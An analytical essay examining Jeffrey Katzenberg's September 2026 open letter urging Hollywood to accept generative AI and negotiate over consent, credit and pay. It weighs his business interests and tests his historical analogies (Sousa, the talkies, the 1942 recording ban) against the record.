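# Jeffrey Katzenberg's September 2026 letter on AI and Hollywood

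## What is the letter, and who wrote it?

On 23 September 2026, Jeffrey Katzenberg posted an open letter titled "The World is Changing: AI For Creativity" on the social network X. Katzenberg is a film executive who co-founded the studio DreamWorks and now invests in technology companies. The letter ran to 2,377 words, according to Geo News' *Jeffrey Katzenberg says Hollywood must accept AI* (2026), and other reporters called it a letter or a manifesto. The sentence "to resist technology is to risk irrelevance" made the headlines. Knapp (2026) put it at the top of *Jeffrey Katzenberg Warns Resisting AI Advancement Is Risking Irrelevance*, a story published that morning by the Hollywood trade site TheWrap.

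According to Allard's *L’IA va-t-elle détruire Hollywood ?* (2026), published by the French site Numerama, Katzenberg uses the letter to ask Hollywood to accept generative AI and negotiate the conditions, and to remind Silicon Valley that it needs creative people. He begins with a scene from his office in Silicon Valley, where the founder of a technology company showed him a finished-looking animated sequence made by AI. Lang (2026) reports in *Katzenberg On AI In Animation, Artist Jobs, And Compensation* that it reminded him of first seeing *Luxo Jr.*, Pixar's 1986 computer-animated short about a desk lamp. Later, an artist he had known for decades asked him whether a similar video meant the end of the profession, and he answered, "Certainly not."

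### The technology and the dispute

Generative AI is software that learns patterns from existing works, called its training data, and then produces new text, images, sound or video. Chatbots are one kind, but the kind most relevant to Katzenberg's letter is the video model, which makes video from a written description, a picture or other footage.

Most video models learn by a method called diffusion. The developer gathers an enormous number of clips, most of them paired with a description of what happens on screen, and adds random noise to each clip until the picture disappears. The software then learns to reverse this. It estimates what noise to remove, compares its estimate with the real clip, and slightly adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, it can start from pure noise and produce a new clip guided only by a sentence. The weights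 don't store films as ordinary files, although a model can sometimes reproduce something very close to a work it learned from. Anyone who has the weights can run and adapt the model, so companies guard them closely.

This design explains much of the anger in Hollywood. A video model can do work that studios used to pay artists for, which raises the prospect of displacement, the loss of paid work to a technology. The model also learned to do that work from films, drawings and performances that artists had already made, which raises the matter of terms, meaning whether the people whose work or likeness is involved give consent, receive credit and get paid.

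The argument over AI in Hollywood was several years old when Katzenberg joined it. During the 2023 strikes, many well-known actors and writers spoke out against using AI to replace jobs in the industry. *A Once Wary Hollywood Slowly Warms to AI* (2026), a July AFP story published in Asharq Al-Awsat, reports that Hollywood has since gone from defending itself against the technology to signing partnerships with AI start-ups and using their tools increasingly openly, while insisting that the creative process will not change. Many artists remained opposed, and Katzenberg wrote in September of "growing fear and resistance" among them. "Resistance" can cover at least four acts: declining to use AI, striking or bargaining against it, suing over it, and lobbying for legal limits on it. These need separate treatment because a person can do one without the others. For example, an animator may use AI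 every working day and still sue the company that trained a model on her drawings.

### Disney, DreamWorks and Quibi

Katzenberg's authority in this dispute comes mostly from animation. He chaired Walt Disney Studios from 1984 to 1994, when it released *The Little Mermaid*, *Beauty and the Beast* and *The Lion King*. He has said each of those films took 125,000 to 135,000 hand-drawn cels, the transparent sheets that hold an animator's drawings. In 1994 he founded DreamWorks with the director Steven Spielberg and the music executive David Geffen, and he later ran its animation business. There he saw computer animation replace drawing by hand, and DreamWorks stopped making hand-drawn features.

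The letter draws on both jobs. Katzenberg tells artists that he understands their fear because he has spent "countless hours" in animation studios watching people rebuild a single second of film for the tenth time. He was there as the executive who decided what the studio would make and with which tools. The artists DreamWorks displaced when it gave up hand-drawn animation experienced the change as the people who lost their places. He can describe first-hand how a studio gets through a change of technology, but employment records would be a better source than his memory for what happened to the people who left.

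His next large venture went badly. Quibi was a streaming service that offered expensively made shows in episodes of ten minutes or less, for people to watch on their phones. Katzenberg and its chief executive, Meg Whitman, raised about $1.75 billion, launched in April 2020, and announced in October of the same year that they would close it. In their farewell message they offered two possible explanations, a weak idea and bad timing, since the service had arrived just as the pandemic kept its intended commuters at home. Quibi has no direct bearing on whether AI can animate a film. It is relevant because the letter rests partly on Katzenberg's judgement of where technology will take entertainment, and in 2020 he was wrong about that with a great deal of other people's money. (Trade reporters have not forgotten. The headline on TheWrap's story about his newest company starts with the words "Forget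 Quibi".)

### WndrCo and the new company

Katzenberg is now a founding partner of WndrCo, a technology investment firm he set up with Sujay Jaswa, formerly the chief financial officer of the file-storage company Dropbox. Two of WndrCo's holdings relate directly to the letter's subject. Cartwheel develops AI tools for animating 3D characters, and Lang mentions WndrCo's stake in it when introducing Katzenberg to readers of the trade site Cartoon Brew. Former Apple engineers founded the other company, Reactor, to make AI video in real time, that is, as fast as the viewer watches it. Geo News described WndrCo's stake in Reactor as "recent" the day after the letter. By December 2024, when investors valued Writer at $1.9 billion, WndrCo also held a share of that company, which sells generative AI to large companies and is less closely related to film.

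Katzenberg's larger interest is newer. On 9 September 2026, two weeks before the letter, the technology publication The Information reported in *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head* that he was starting a company with the former head of Sora, the video model and app from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Citing unnamed people familiar with the plan, it said the company would train its own video models and try to win over filmmakers, and that the founders were already talking to investors. A short item in the Chinese business press, 钛媒体's *Jeffrey Katzenberg与前Sora负责人计划创办AI视频初创公司*, also gives the date and the partner's name, Bill Peebles.

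On 25 September, two days after the letter, Katzenberg announced on the record that he would launch an animation studio to make film and television programmes with the new tools. "It is time for artists, creatives, storytellers, to actually seize the day," he told Waxman (2026) in *Forget Quibi; Jeffrey Katzenberg Is Launching a Next-Gen AI Animation Studio*. He also repeated, in nearly the same words, the letter's prediction that lower costs will mean more films, and added that there would be more jobs.

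It remains unclear whether the studio and the model company are one venture. A studio makes programmes and sells them to audiences or distributors, while the company in The Information's report would build technology and sell it to the people who make programmes. But a single company could easily do both, with its own studio as the first customer for its model, and the two plans surfaced within about two weeks of each other, with the same founder and the same technology. In October The Information's *Utopai Becomes a Unicorn as Video AI Takes Off* described Katzenberg and the former Sora head as launching "a new AI film company", which could describe either. A single venture seems likelier, though this is an inference. If there are two, Katzenberg has an even wider interest in the letter's subject.

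Plans for the model company, at least, have advanced since the letter. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* recounts that OpenAI had dropped Sora earlier in 2026, along with other projects that used a lot of computing power. In mid-October the same publication reported that OpenAI was discussing reviving the model through Katzenberg's start-up, which would adapt Sora and sell software or services based on it to professional film-makers. 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), a Chinese account of that report, adds that OpenAI would receive shares in return and that Jaswa is the third founder. Andreessen Horowitz, one of the biggest venture capital firms, was among the possible investors. The start-up had no public name, and neither side had commented. 杨 (2026), in *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora*, notes that the parties had not agreed terms or decided whether the start-up would get Sora's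 weights.

If the start-up gets the weights, it would own or control a working video model without having to train one, but it would also take on any disputes over the material used to train Sora. Otherwise, it would depend on OpenAI for access to the model. Either way, if OpenAI takes shares, it would gain from the success of a company whose co-founder had just urged Hollywood to stop fighting AI.

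It is unclear whether Katzenberg told his readers any of this. Geo News, which summarises the letter at some length, gives the Reactor stake as its own background and reports no disclosure by Katzenberg, but a summary can easily leave a disclosure out. He was open about his general position. The letter's first scene takes place in his Silicon Valley office, he posts under a handle that includes the letters WNDR, and in a companion piece for TheWrap he wrote that his decade in technology and his ties to Hollywood gave him "a responsibility to speak honestly to both". Readers of the trade press could have known about the start-up a fortnight before the letter, and everyone could read about the studio two days after it. But a working animator who read the letter on X on 23 September might have known about neither. It would have been more useful for her to know that Katzenberg, who was advising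 her to negotiate over AI, was reportedly raising money to sell it to her industry.

### What Katzenberg said earlier

The letter was the latest of several public statements by Katzenberg, and its main theme dates back to at least 2023. That year he described AI as "a new paintbrush or a new camera", in the same remarks in which he forecast that animation would soon need less than a tenth of its former labour. Cartoon Brew's *AI Will Cut Animation Labor And Production Time By 90%* reports that he placed AI in a line of tools from the pen to the printing press to the movie camera, each of which, he said, had expanded creativity. He also said he knew of no industry that AI would affect more than media and entertainment.

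On 10 December 2024, the day after OpenAI released Sora to the public, he spoke at a *Fortune* conference in San Francisco, with Jaswa and the chief executive of Writer beside him on stage. By then he was talking about how artists had received the tools. He said the leading writers and showrunners (the people in charge of television series) he knew had "almost across the board" found AI helpful, and that it had made them more productive and widened the range of their work. Del Rey (2024), who reported the event in *DreamWorks cofounder Jeffrey Katzenberg says top Hollywood writers and showrunners are welcoming*, contrasted this with the anxiety of the wider creative workforce. Much of the difference comes from whom Katzenberg was describing. Famous showrunners employ other people and are likely to keep control of their work whatever the tools. Junior storyboard artists don't have that control,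 and are unlikely to be among his friends. Jaswa admitted at the same event that WndrCo was betting AI would improve industries rather than destroy them because the partners thought artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most of what people can do, was a long way off. If they were wrong about that, he said, "all bets are off".

Katzenberg gave an earlier version of the warning about irrelevance to an audience of business people at an Axios conference in New York on 4 June 2025. He compared AI with the arrival of Pixar's *Toy Story* thirty years earlier, recalling that the animators most afraid of the computer were the ones it was going to disrupt, and that those who learned to use it as a new pencil prospered. *Hollywood Veteran Katzenberg on AI* (Kirsner, 2025) quotes his conclusion that "if change is uncomfortable, irrelevance is going to be a whole lot harder." The sentence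 that made headlines in September 2026 was a tighter version of this one. He also acknowledged in New York that AI would probably not follow the course of computer animation exactly, and that it could threaten companies that depend on controlling their stories and characters.

In spring 2026 he sounded more excited about the technology and, oddly, more relaxed about its effects. In a television interview, written up by Fox Business as *Hollywood titan believes AI is a 'revolutionary moment' reshaping industries*, he called the moment revolutionary where others might say evolutionary, but dismissed the question of whether animators should fear for their jobs because the human touch is essential to great storytelling. He compared AI's output to competent prose "missing the poetry that comes with real creativity". He still wanted people to be more open to the tools.

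By September he had changed his mind on one point, or at least his way of putting it. In the letter he grants that artists have reason to worry, and that some of the jobs lost in earlier changes of technology never came back. The main new element is a practical demand, absent from reports of his 2024, 2025 and spring 2026 appearances, that artists fight over consent, credit and pay. Some of the change may come from what he had seen, since Waxman writes that he had spent the previous eight months following generative AI closely. But he was also becoming a founder in those months, and a founder who needs film-makers to adopt his model has more reason than an investor to offer them something rather than just tell them not to worry.

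### What a financial interest proves

Katzenberg's advice suits his business interests. If the reports are right, his company has to win over film-makers, the people he is writing to. Each one who stops refusing AI and starts discussing the price becomes a possible customer. That is a reason to want more evidence from him than from someone with nothing to sell.

Katzenberg's interest doesn't make his claims false. Budgets and schedules can show whether AI has cut the cost of animation, and contracts and court rulings can show whether artists can win good terms. Where such records exist, readers can check his claims against them, and his motives then hardly matter. His motives matter most when readers have only his word, as with his claim that showrunners like AI almost across the board.

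Katzenberg was praising AI as a new paintbrush in 2023, long before The Information reported the venture with Peebles. That also counts against the suspicion that he holds these views because he has a company to promote. WndrCo was already investing in technology, so he was never quite neutral, but it is at least as plausible that he invested in AI because he believed in it as that he believed in it because he had invested. If so, his stake suggests that he means what he writes. That may not make him right, because by all appearances he also believed in Quibi, which failed.

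One part of the letter even seems to go against his interest. A company that trains video models needs existing films, and a rule requiring consent and payment would make those films more expensive to use. Perhaps he thinks peace with Hollywood requires such a rule, and perhaps he also expects to meet its terms more easily than his rivals because he has known the heads of the studios for decades. Both are guesses, but they show how hard it is to infer a person's argument from his investments. The artists on the other side also have a stake, since their living depends on the outcome, and that is no reason to dismiss their case.

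A writer with a stake in the subject can slant an account through what he emphasizes and leaves out, without stating anything false, and omissions are harder to spot than errors. Lang's main complaint about the letter concerns an omission. Katzenberg forecasts more films, and cheaper and bolder ones, but offers little explanation of how they would create work for the people whose jobs disappear.

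## What does the letter argue?

Katzenberg argues that generative AI will remain part of film-making whatever Hollywood does, so artists should bargain over how companies use it rather than keep trying to get rid of it. He also includes some history, a theory of creativity, a warning and a promise. An artist could reasonably follow the advice and doubt much of the rest.

Reporters quoted many of the letter's main sentences, but each chose different ones, so the order of the middle part is less certain than its content. They mostly paraphrased two passages, one about what a chatbot told Katzenberg about creativity and the other about what he wants Silicon Valley to understand.

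### The argument in order

Katzenberg starts with the technology founder's demonstration. In the opening lines, which Lang reproduces, he calls the AI-made scene "fully realized, beautifully lit, well-composed". The comparison with *Luxo Jr.* suggests how much AI video could improve. Pixar's film about a lamp ran for about two minutes in 1986, and nine years later the company released *Toy Story*, a full-length feature. If AI video is now where computer animation was in 1986, its present faults offer little reassurance.

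The artist who later asked Katzenberg about a similar video wanted to know whether her profession was over. His answer, "Certainly not," doesn't tell her whether she will have a job, because a profession can survive while many of the people in it lose their jobs. Katzenberg goes on to give examples of this.

Katzenberg sympathizes with opponents of AI and doesn't treat them as ignorant. Knapp quotes him describing Hollywood's pushback as "the collective effort of people who are deeply passionate about their craft". Because he agrees that their fear is reasonable, he can't simply tell artists that they have nothing to lose, which is roughly what he told a television interviewer that spring.

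Katzenberg then appeals to earlier technologies, citing Thomas Edison's inventions, the tools Charlie Chaplin adopted, sound, colour and computer animation. He says film has "grown larger in the process" of absorbing such changes. One of his more important examples is the musicians who played in cinema orchestra pits during silent films and lost that work when sound arrived. He acknowledges that "those pit jobs did not come back", but points to what sound made possible, including the movie musical, the modern film score and sound design.

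The other is John Philip Sousa, the American bandleader and composer, who campaigned against recorded music in the early twentieth century. In Katzenberg's account, the campaign helped bring about the Copyright Act of 1909, and though Sousa failed to stop the technology, he "changed the terms under which it could use his work", as quoted in *Founder of Quibi Posts 2,394-Word Essay on X*, a sceptical report for the technology site Gizmodo (Pearl, 2026). Katzenberg uses the pit musicians to show that a new technology can destroy jobs for good, and Sousa to show that people who can't stop it may still get something from it.

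Katzenberg sees creativity as what artists can offer the other side in exchange for what they want. He recalls asking a chatbot to describe the difference between reasoning and creating, and writes that its answer changed how he thinks about almost everything in the industry. Pearl omits the explanation, saying that nobody but Katzenberg has ever confused the two. Geo News quotes a line, probably from the same passage, in which Katzenberg writes that human creativity "takes a blank page and conjures a single right answer where there was none".

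This description is slightly odd, because a blank page could become many good stories, and a single right answer is more typical of arithmetic. Katzenberg may mean that once an artist finds the right version, the others look wrong. That would fit his memory of animators rebuilding one second of film for the tenth time because the ninth "wasn't quite right". It is also odd that he got this idea about what chatbots can't do from a chatbot, although explaining creativity is easier than having it, and the evidence on machine creativity doesn't depend on his source.

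Even if Katzenberg is right, some artists' jobs are safer than others. On a studio film, a director or supervising animator usually decides that the ninth version is wrong, and somebody else makes the tenth. If software can produce versions cheaply and only a person can choose among them, the director and supervising animator are safe, but the artists who redraw the versions may lose their jobs.

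"Hollywood needs to accept that AI is not going away," Katzenberg writes in a passage that Geo News quotes. He argues that trying to get rid of it leaves people with less energy for "deciding the terms on which it will exist". Lang identifies those terms as consent, credit and pay. Katzenberg admits that he doesn't have all the answers, and cites Quibi as proof, but he insists that "how we come through this is a choice".

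Katzenberg expects that, as costs fall, "more films will get made, not fewer", and studios will take more risks. He also expects "more seats at the table" and new forms of storytelling.

In the coverage, the letter's message to Silicon Valley is shorter. Allard reports it as a reminder that the technology industry needs creators. This follows from the passage on creativity, because if models can't originate a story worth watching, the companies that build them depend on people who can. It also supports the advice to artists, since a company has a reason to pay for what it needs. But the industry could need creators and still need very few of them. A developer could act on Katzenberg's reminder by hiring a dozen celebrated directors and still take no interest in what happens to several thousand animators.

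### Four kinds of claim

The letter's main claims are of four kinds, and different evidence would count against each.

| Claim | Kind | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI is not going away | Forecast | Film-makers abandon it, or courts, costs or audiences drive it out |
| Those who resist it risk irrelevance | Conditional | Artists and studios that refuse AI keep their audiences and incomes |
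| Artists should negotiate the terms | Prescription | Some other use of their effort would serve them better |
| Cheaper production will bring more films and more work | Promise | Costs stay high, studios keep the savings, or the extra films employ too few people |

The forecast that AI is "not going away" is the safest of these claims, partly because it is so modest. OpenAI dropped Sora earlier in 2026, but other companies' video models remained, and a technology can outlast any one product. The forecast would be true whether AI did some background work in the effects department or replaced most of the people who make an animated film, though an artist would feel very differently about those two outcomes.

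The warning that people who refuse AI risk irrelevance depends on the forecast that AI will stay, since people who refuse a passing fashion lose nothing when it passes. But the forecast isn't enough to establish the warning. Cinema was here to stay in 1920, and stage actors who never made a film could still have long careers. Katzenberg must also assume that audiences or employers will prefer the work of people who use AI, and by enough to drive out the rest. His support for this in 2025, when Kirsner reported an earlier version of the warning, was the experience of animators after *Toy Story*, which covers only one craft and one change of tools. The word "risk" also makes the warning hard to refute, because someone who refuses AI and prospers may only have been lucky.

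The advice to negotiate also depends on the forecast that AI will stay, but only loosely, because an artist who thinks AI will probably stay already has reason to want terms. It depends more on Katzenberg's claims that artists can win good terms, which he takes from Sousa, and that they have something to bargain with, which he takes from his theory of creativity. If either claim is false, negotiating may be a waste of time even if AI does stay.

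The case for consent and payment doesn't depend on the warning. An illustrator who never uses AI and keeps all her clients for life still has a reason to want both, because a developer can train a model on her drawings. Consent may matter most to artists who refuse to use AI, because a right to consent would let them keep their work out of training.

The advice does not depend on the promise either. In 2023, Cartoon Brew reported Katzenberg as saying that a world-class animated film had once taken 500 artists five years, and that within three years it would take less than a tenth of that work. If he is right, studios would need to make more than ten times as many such films to employ as many artists as before. They may do so, but lower costs don't guarantee it.

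In the letter, Katzenberg promises more films and more seats at the table, but a "seat" could belong to an employee or to an independent film-maker working alone with a computer. Two days later he told Waxman explicitly that there would be more jobs. He was also more careful about the cause, saying "if barriers and cost come down" where he had written "as the barriers and the costs come down".

If AI does not expand opportunities as Katzenberg promises, artists have more reason to negotiate, but they should ask for different terms. Artists who expect a boom would want a share of the profits and good credits on the new films, while those who expect most of their jobs to go would want severance, minimum crew sizes and payment for the past work used to train the models. The second group would want these soon, while studios still need them enough to listen. In Geo News's account, Katzenberg expects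 AI to expand opportunities once creative people have agreed on the terms, so the promise depends on the negotiation succeeding.

Other people in Hollywood hold the letter's central position without its warning. The producer Cary Woods, who made *Kids* and *Gummo*, supports AI as a tool because of what it might allow film-makers to put on screen. In *Hollywood's AI debate risks forgetting great stories still matter*, Woods (2026) calls artists' concerns about ownership, compensation and consent legitimate, and cites Steven Soderbergh's documentary about John Lennon, which mixes AI-generated video with archive material. Someone could agree with all of this and still think that a director who wants nothing to do with AI will be fine.

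### What counts as resisting?

Woods opposes only people who would "reject the technology outright". That is a narrow sense of resistance, and many of the artists fighting AI companies wouldn't say it describes them. In a wider sense, strikes, lawsuits and lobbying are also resistance. Katzenberg doesn't specify which sense he means in his most quoted sentence, "to resist technology is to risk irrelevance".

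The wide sense is inconsistent with the rest of the letter. Sousa resisted by campaigning in public against recorded music and pressing Congress to change the law, and Katzenberg holds him up as a man who got results. Strikes and lawsuits can work in the same way. A union that strikes over AI normally goes back to work when it has a contract, and the writers and actors who struck in 2023 returned with contracts that included clauses on AI. An artist who sues a developer may want a court to shut the model down, but she may equally want damages, or a settlement in which the company pays for a licence. Even declining to use AI can be a bargaining move if enough people do it together and say what would change their minds.

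So Katzenberg objects to the aim of making AI disappear, not to a set of specific acts. This reading fits his complaint about wasted energy and makes the letter consistent. It also makes the headline sentence rather misleading, since someone who read only that sentence would probably conclude that Katzenberg wanted artists to drop their lawsuits.

People get good terms when they can credibly threaten to walk away, and an artist who announces that AI is coming whatever she does has given up some of that threat. A developer might prefer to negotiate with a Hollywood that has already "accepted" AI, because only the price would be left to discuss. Katzenberg could reply that a threat has to be believable, and every developer knows that no union can abolish video models. Actors can still refuse to perform, though, and copyright owners can refuse to license their films and sue companies that use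 them anyway. On this view, artists should give up only the threat they could never carry out. That would be good advice only if they keep the others, and "accept" is a poor word for an attitude that includes being ready to strike.

Katzenberg makes the same distinction less successfully when he writes that the pit musicians "were not Luddites". He uses the name in its everyday sense of people who hate technology, but the original Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. Pearl objects that the Luddites fought a targeted campaign to protect their livelihoods and spared machines that did not affect them. If so, they too cared about terms and used sabotage to try to get them.

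### The best and worst cases for the letter

On a generous reading, Katzenberg is giving tactical advice to people he partly sides with. They can't get rid of AI, but they can still influence how companies use it, and they probably have the most influence now, while developers want Hollywood's films, skills and approval. They should therefore use every means they have, including lawsuits and strikes, to secure consent, credit and pay. Technology companies should agree to this because they have no future in entertainment without people who can tell stories. Many union negotiators could endorse this argument, which doesn't depend on the promise of more work and reduces the warning about irrelevance to little more than a reminder to keep negotiating.

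Pearl reads the letter much less kindly, as a claim that "resistance is futile" and that the industry must embrace AI "or else". On that reading, Katzenberg presents AI as inevitable to discourage opposition. He admits that people will lose their jobs, consoles them with the growth of an art form that may no longer employ them, and leaves the terms so vague that any company could claim to support them. Pearl remarks that the letter's tone is optimistic, though the picture may be bleak. Katzenberg's plan to launch an AI animation studio makes this reading tempting but doesn't prove it.

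The generous reading fits the words better. If Katzenberg thought resistance was futile, he would have no reason to bring up Sousa and would be unlikely to say that the terms are everything. But Pearl's reading is a fair response to what Katzenberg chose to emphasise. He warns resisters in a quotable sentence, and gives far less help to people who accept his advice and want to know how to begin.

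### Who would negotiate, and for whom?

Coverage of the letter mentions no negotiator for either side. Katzenberg writes of "Hollywood" as if it were one party, but studios and artists want different things from AI. A studio that cuts its animation costs keeps the savings unless a contract requires it to share them, so artists and studios are often opposed over jobs lost to AI.

This affects each of the three terms. American unions bargain with employers over pay and working conditions. A developer that employs no animators has no general duty to bargain with the animators' union, even if its model learned from their films. Consent has a similar problem, because under US law an employer normally owns the copyright in what its staff create as part of their jobs. A developer that wanted to train a model on *Shrek* would therefore go to Universal, which owns DreamWorks Animation, and "Hollywood"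 could consent and be paid without any of the film's artists having a say.

Five weeks before the letter, Rushfield (2026) reported in *First Look* that Kathleen Kennedy, the producer and former head of Lucasfilm, had already convened private meetings among Oscar winners, actors, studio executives and people from Silicon Valley. Rushfield, who took part, presented the group's first public framework, which favours AI under human control. These talks at least brought the different parties together, but an invited group can't bind an unwilling studio or developer. Oscar winners, like the showrunners Katzenberg quoted in 2024, also have less to fear from AI than most of the people who work for them.

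The largest gap, as Lang complains, concerns artists who lose their work. Katzenberg's three terms, consent, credit and pay, wouldn't necessarily help them, because they apply to people whose work or likeness a company uses. For example, a studio might not hire a young storyboard artist because the director now sketches scenes with AI. If no developer ever collected her drawings, she has nothing to consent to or be paid for. She would need other help, such as retraining, a minimum crew size or a fund for displaced workers. Katzenberg's pit musicians were in much the same position, since payment for the use of recordings would have helped a cinema violinist in 1929 only if he had made recordings.

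## Do the historical examples support him?

Katzenberg gets the outline of his history right. Sousa helped win a new copyright law, sound film put cinema musicians out of work, and animation grew after studios adopted computers. But Katzenberg judges each change mainly by what it did for the art form, and an artist deciding how to respond to AI needs to know what happened to people in her position.

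### Sousa and the two-cent royalty

In 1906 an American company could buy one copy of a march, record it, and sell thousands of records without paying the composer anything more. It could do the same with piano rolls, the perforated paper that operated player pianos. Sousa (1906), in *The Menace of Mechanical Music*, attacked this practice and nearly everything else about the machines. He predicted that families would stop playing instruments at home, that music teachers would lose their pupils, and that the "national throat" would weaken from lack of singing. He also admitted that he was "swayed in part by personal interest", and told readers he was writing because Congress was considering a copyright bill.

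*John Philip Sousa and “The Menace of Mechanical Music”*, by the music historian Warfield (2009), argues that the essay belonged to Sousa's campaign for that bill. Sousa sold sheet music to amateurs, who then bought tickets to hear his band, and concertgoers went home and bought more sheet music. Records threatened this arrangement. Sousa wrote about the death of home music because he knew how little audiences cared about composers' rights. He knew this because in 1879 he had orchestrated and conducted one of the many American productions of *H.M.S. Pinafore* that paid Gilbert and Sullivan nothing.

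Record companies called Sousa a hypocrite, with some reason. His band had released several hundred recordings by 1905, though he told Congress that he had taken no personal part in them. One newspaper pointed out that the law he wanted would make phonograph companies pay a royalty but would not restrict the phonograph itself. Katzenberg is right that Sousa "did not stop the technology", but Sousa wanted to be paid and had never asked Congress to stop it.

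The courts did not help him. In February 1908 the Supreme Court ruled against a music publisher that had sued a company that sold piano rolls. Justice Day (1908), in *White-Smith Music Publishing Company v. Apollo Company*, defined a copy of a piece of music as a written or printed record of it "in intelligible notation". Even the people who made piano rolls could not normally read them as music, so he held that a roll was part of a machine and that making one did not infringe the composer's copyright. He accepted that manufacturers might be using music without paying for it, but left that problem to Congress.

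Congress responded a year later with *An Act To amend and consolidate the Acts respecting copyright* (1909), which let composers control recordings of their music. But once a copyright owner had let one company record a piece, any other manufacturer could record it too by paying the owner two cents for each roll or record. Lawyers call this a compulsory licence because the owner can't refuse the use. The owner could demand a sworn monthly report of the number made, and if a manufacturer didn't pay, a court could add up to three times the royalty due. Congress limited the right to music published after the Act took effect. Sousa had published his most famous march, "The Stars and Stripes Forever", in 1897, so he had no claim to the two cents when companies recorded it.

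This was less than Sousa had wanted. In the essay, he wrote that if he had absolute control over his compositions, his name might appear less often in the record catalogues, which suggests that he wanted the power to refuse. After 1909 he could refuse recordings of a composition only until he had allowed someone to record it. Of the three terms Katzenberg recommends, composers won pay and a little consent. Warfield recounts that in 1924 Sousa was still complaining to Congress that the compulsory licence had cost him money. The rate stayed at two cents until 1978, by which time consumer prices had risen more than sixfold.

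Sousa also had a powerful and rather awkward ally in Aeolian, a leading player-piano company. In 1902 Aeolian had signed contracts with many of the major music publishers that gave it the right to make rolls of their music if a court ever found that such a right existed. It then paid for the lawsuit that might establish the right. Mostly IP History's *Player Pianos and the Origins of Compulsory Licensing* (2018) puts its legal bill at $50,000 by 1906, and describes how rival manufacturers warned Congress of a monopoly. Congress made the licence compulsory largely to prevent one. So composers were asking for a right that a technology company also wanted, because it expected to hold the licences. An AI developer with good connections at the film studios might support a consent rule for the same reason.

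The 1909 Act did nothing for the performers whom recordings replaced. It let people register maps, lectures and photographs for copyright, but not recordings or performances. Federal copyright did not cover sound recordings until 1972. A violinist who played on a record normally got a fee for the session and no share of the sales. Sousa told a reporter in 1890 that a phonograph company was paying his Marine Band players a dollar an hour.

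Katzenberg is therefore right that Sousa "changed the terms", but Sousa changed them for composers, and a recorded march still needs someone to write it. In an animated film, the studio that owns the copyright is roughly in the composer's position. Many of the animators are closer to the violinist, because they were paid a wage for their work and have no legal claim on its later use.

### The cinema musicians

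Cinema had created many of the musicians' jobs that sound film destroyed. The first exhibitors tried showing films without music, but audiences missed it. International Musician, the musicians' union journal, recalled in 1931 that film theatres had become "a source of great employment". By then, most of those jobs were in danger or gone. This history helps Katzenberg's general case, since a new technology had made work for the same people.

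About 20,000 musicians worked in American cinemas in 1928, and 9,885 of them had lost their jobs within two years, according to an August 1931 government estimate quoted in *The Birth of the Talkies*, a history of early sound film. In New York City the number fell from 3,200 to 1,500 by 1931. *Musicians vs the Talkies*, from the union's New York branch, Local 802 AFM, explains why theatre owners were in such a hurry. Sound equipment cost between $9,000 and $15,000, while a 15-piece orchestra could cost close to $50,000 a year. On those figures, an owner who dismissed the orchestra could recover the price of the equipment in about ten to sixteen weeks.

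The musicians tried most forms of resistance now open to artists. In St. Louis they struck in 1927 and won seven weeks' full pay, during which they played nothing because the films already had sound. Some theatres elsewhere agreed to pay an orchestra to play for 90 seconds between shows. Such deals delayed job losses a little. Variety (1928) reported in November that the Loew's cinema chain had dropped around 125 musicians in the New York area and that most were still out of work. In 1929 the San Francisco union sued unsuccessfully to stop theatres using sound equipment unless they also employed live musicians.

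The national union then appealed to the public. Harvard Business Reports (1930) describes the union's plan to advertise in 800 newspapers, and notes that sound pictures had already weakened musicians' bargaining power in San Francisco and elsewhere. Smithsonian Magazine's *Musicians Wage War Against Evil Robots* puts the campaign's cost at more than $500,000. The union asked readers to demand human players, in advertisements that showed a sinister robot taking over the music, but audiences kept buying tickets to sound films.

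Meanwhile the president of the musicians' union, Joseph Weber, assured members that the industry would return to "the human element" within a year or so. *The New York Times* argued in April 1929 that the crisis was over because film studios were now hiring their own orchestras. Studios were hiring, but one studio orchestra could supply music to every cinema that showed the film, so they could employ only a small fraction of the musicians who had lost their jobs.

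Government investigators recorded what happened to a few of the others, and *The Birth of the Talkies* reprints two of their cases. A 56-year-old man who knew no other trade was living on savings he feared would not last the winter. A pianist who had earned about $40 a week took the civil-service examination to become a translator. His wife had lost her occasional sewing work, and at times the family did not know where the next day's food would come from.

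Other people benefited from sound. George and Ira Gershwin signed a $100,000 contract with the Fox studio at the end of 1929, and many songwriters followed them to Hollywood. Projectionists gained too, because union theatres now needed two licensed operators for a sound projector, where one man and a boy had managed before. The union for stage employees and projectionists grew from 24,342 members in 1926 to about 32,000 in 1931. But the government investigators found that the new projectionists were not former pit musicians, and that the two unions had no arrangement for moving anyone from one job to the other.

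The Depression makes it harder to say how much of the musicians' hardship came from sound. According to Hansard (1931), when an MP asked the British labour minister about this in July 1931, she replied that 4,478 musicians were registered as unemployed and that she had no information on how far talking films were to blame. The timing is clearer in America, where owners were dismissing orchestras in 1928, while the economy was booming. In July 1929 the general manager of Fox said that cinemas were doing 30 per cent more business than the year before. Most of the musicians probably lost their jobs because of sound, and the Depression helps explain why so few found new ones.

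Katzenberg weighs these losses against "an art form vastly larger than the one it disrupted", a phrase Lang quotes. He is right about the growth. But the musicians' experience fits poorly with his warning that people who resist technology risk irrelevance. Cinema owners no longer needed violinists, so one who welcomed the talkies lost his job as quickly as one who picketed them. The St. Louis players who resisted at least got seven weeks' pay.

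### Musicians who refused to record

The union did much better in the 1940s. Brooks (1997), reviewing James Kraft's book *Stage to Studio*, calls technological unemployment "an inevitable consequence" of Edison's invention of recording. Even if it was, musicians could still argue about who should bear the cost. On 1 August 1942 James Caesar Petrillo, who had succeeded Weber as president of the union, ordered its members to stop making records. He complained that radio stations and jukeboxes were using records to replace the musicians who played on them.

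The record companies had stockpiled recordings before the ban, and they kept going for a time by reissuing old ones and recording singers with a choir instead of a band. Decca settled in the autumn of 1943. RCA Victor and Columbia held out until November 1944, while the union defied an order from the National War Labor Board and a personal request from President Roosevelt. Under the settlements, the companies paid a small royalty on each record sold into a union fund, which hired musicians to give free public concerts.

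This case is a problem for the letter's most quoted sentence. The musicians refused to work with the technology, holding out against the biggest companies for more than two years, and won money that nobody had offered them before. They also won a kind of payment missing from Katzenberg's list. The 1909 royalty went to people whose music the companies used, but the fund could hire a trumpeter who had never made a record, so it reached some of the people recording had put out of work. An AI equivalent would be a levy on films made with video models, used to fund work for displaced animators.

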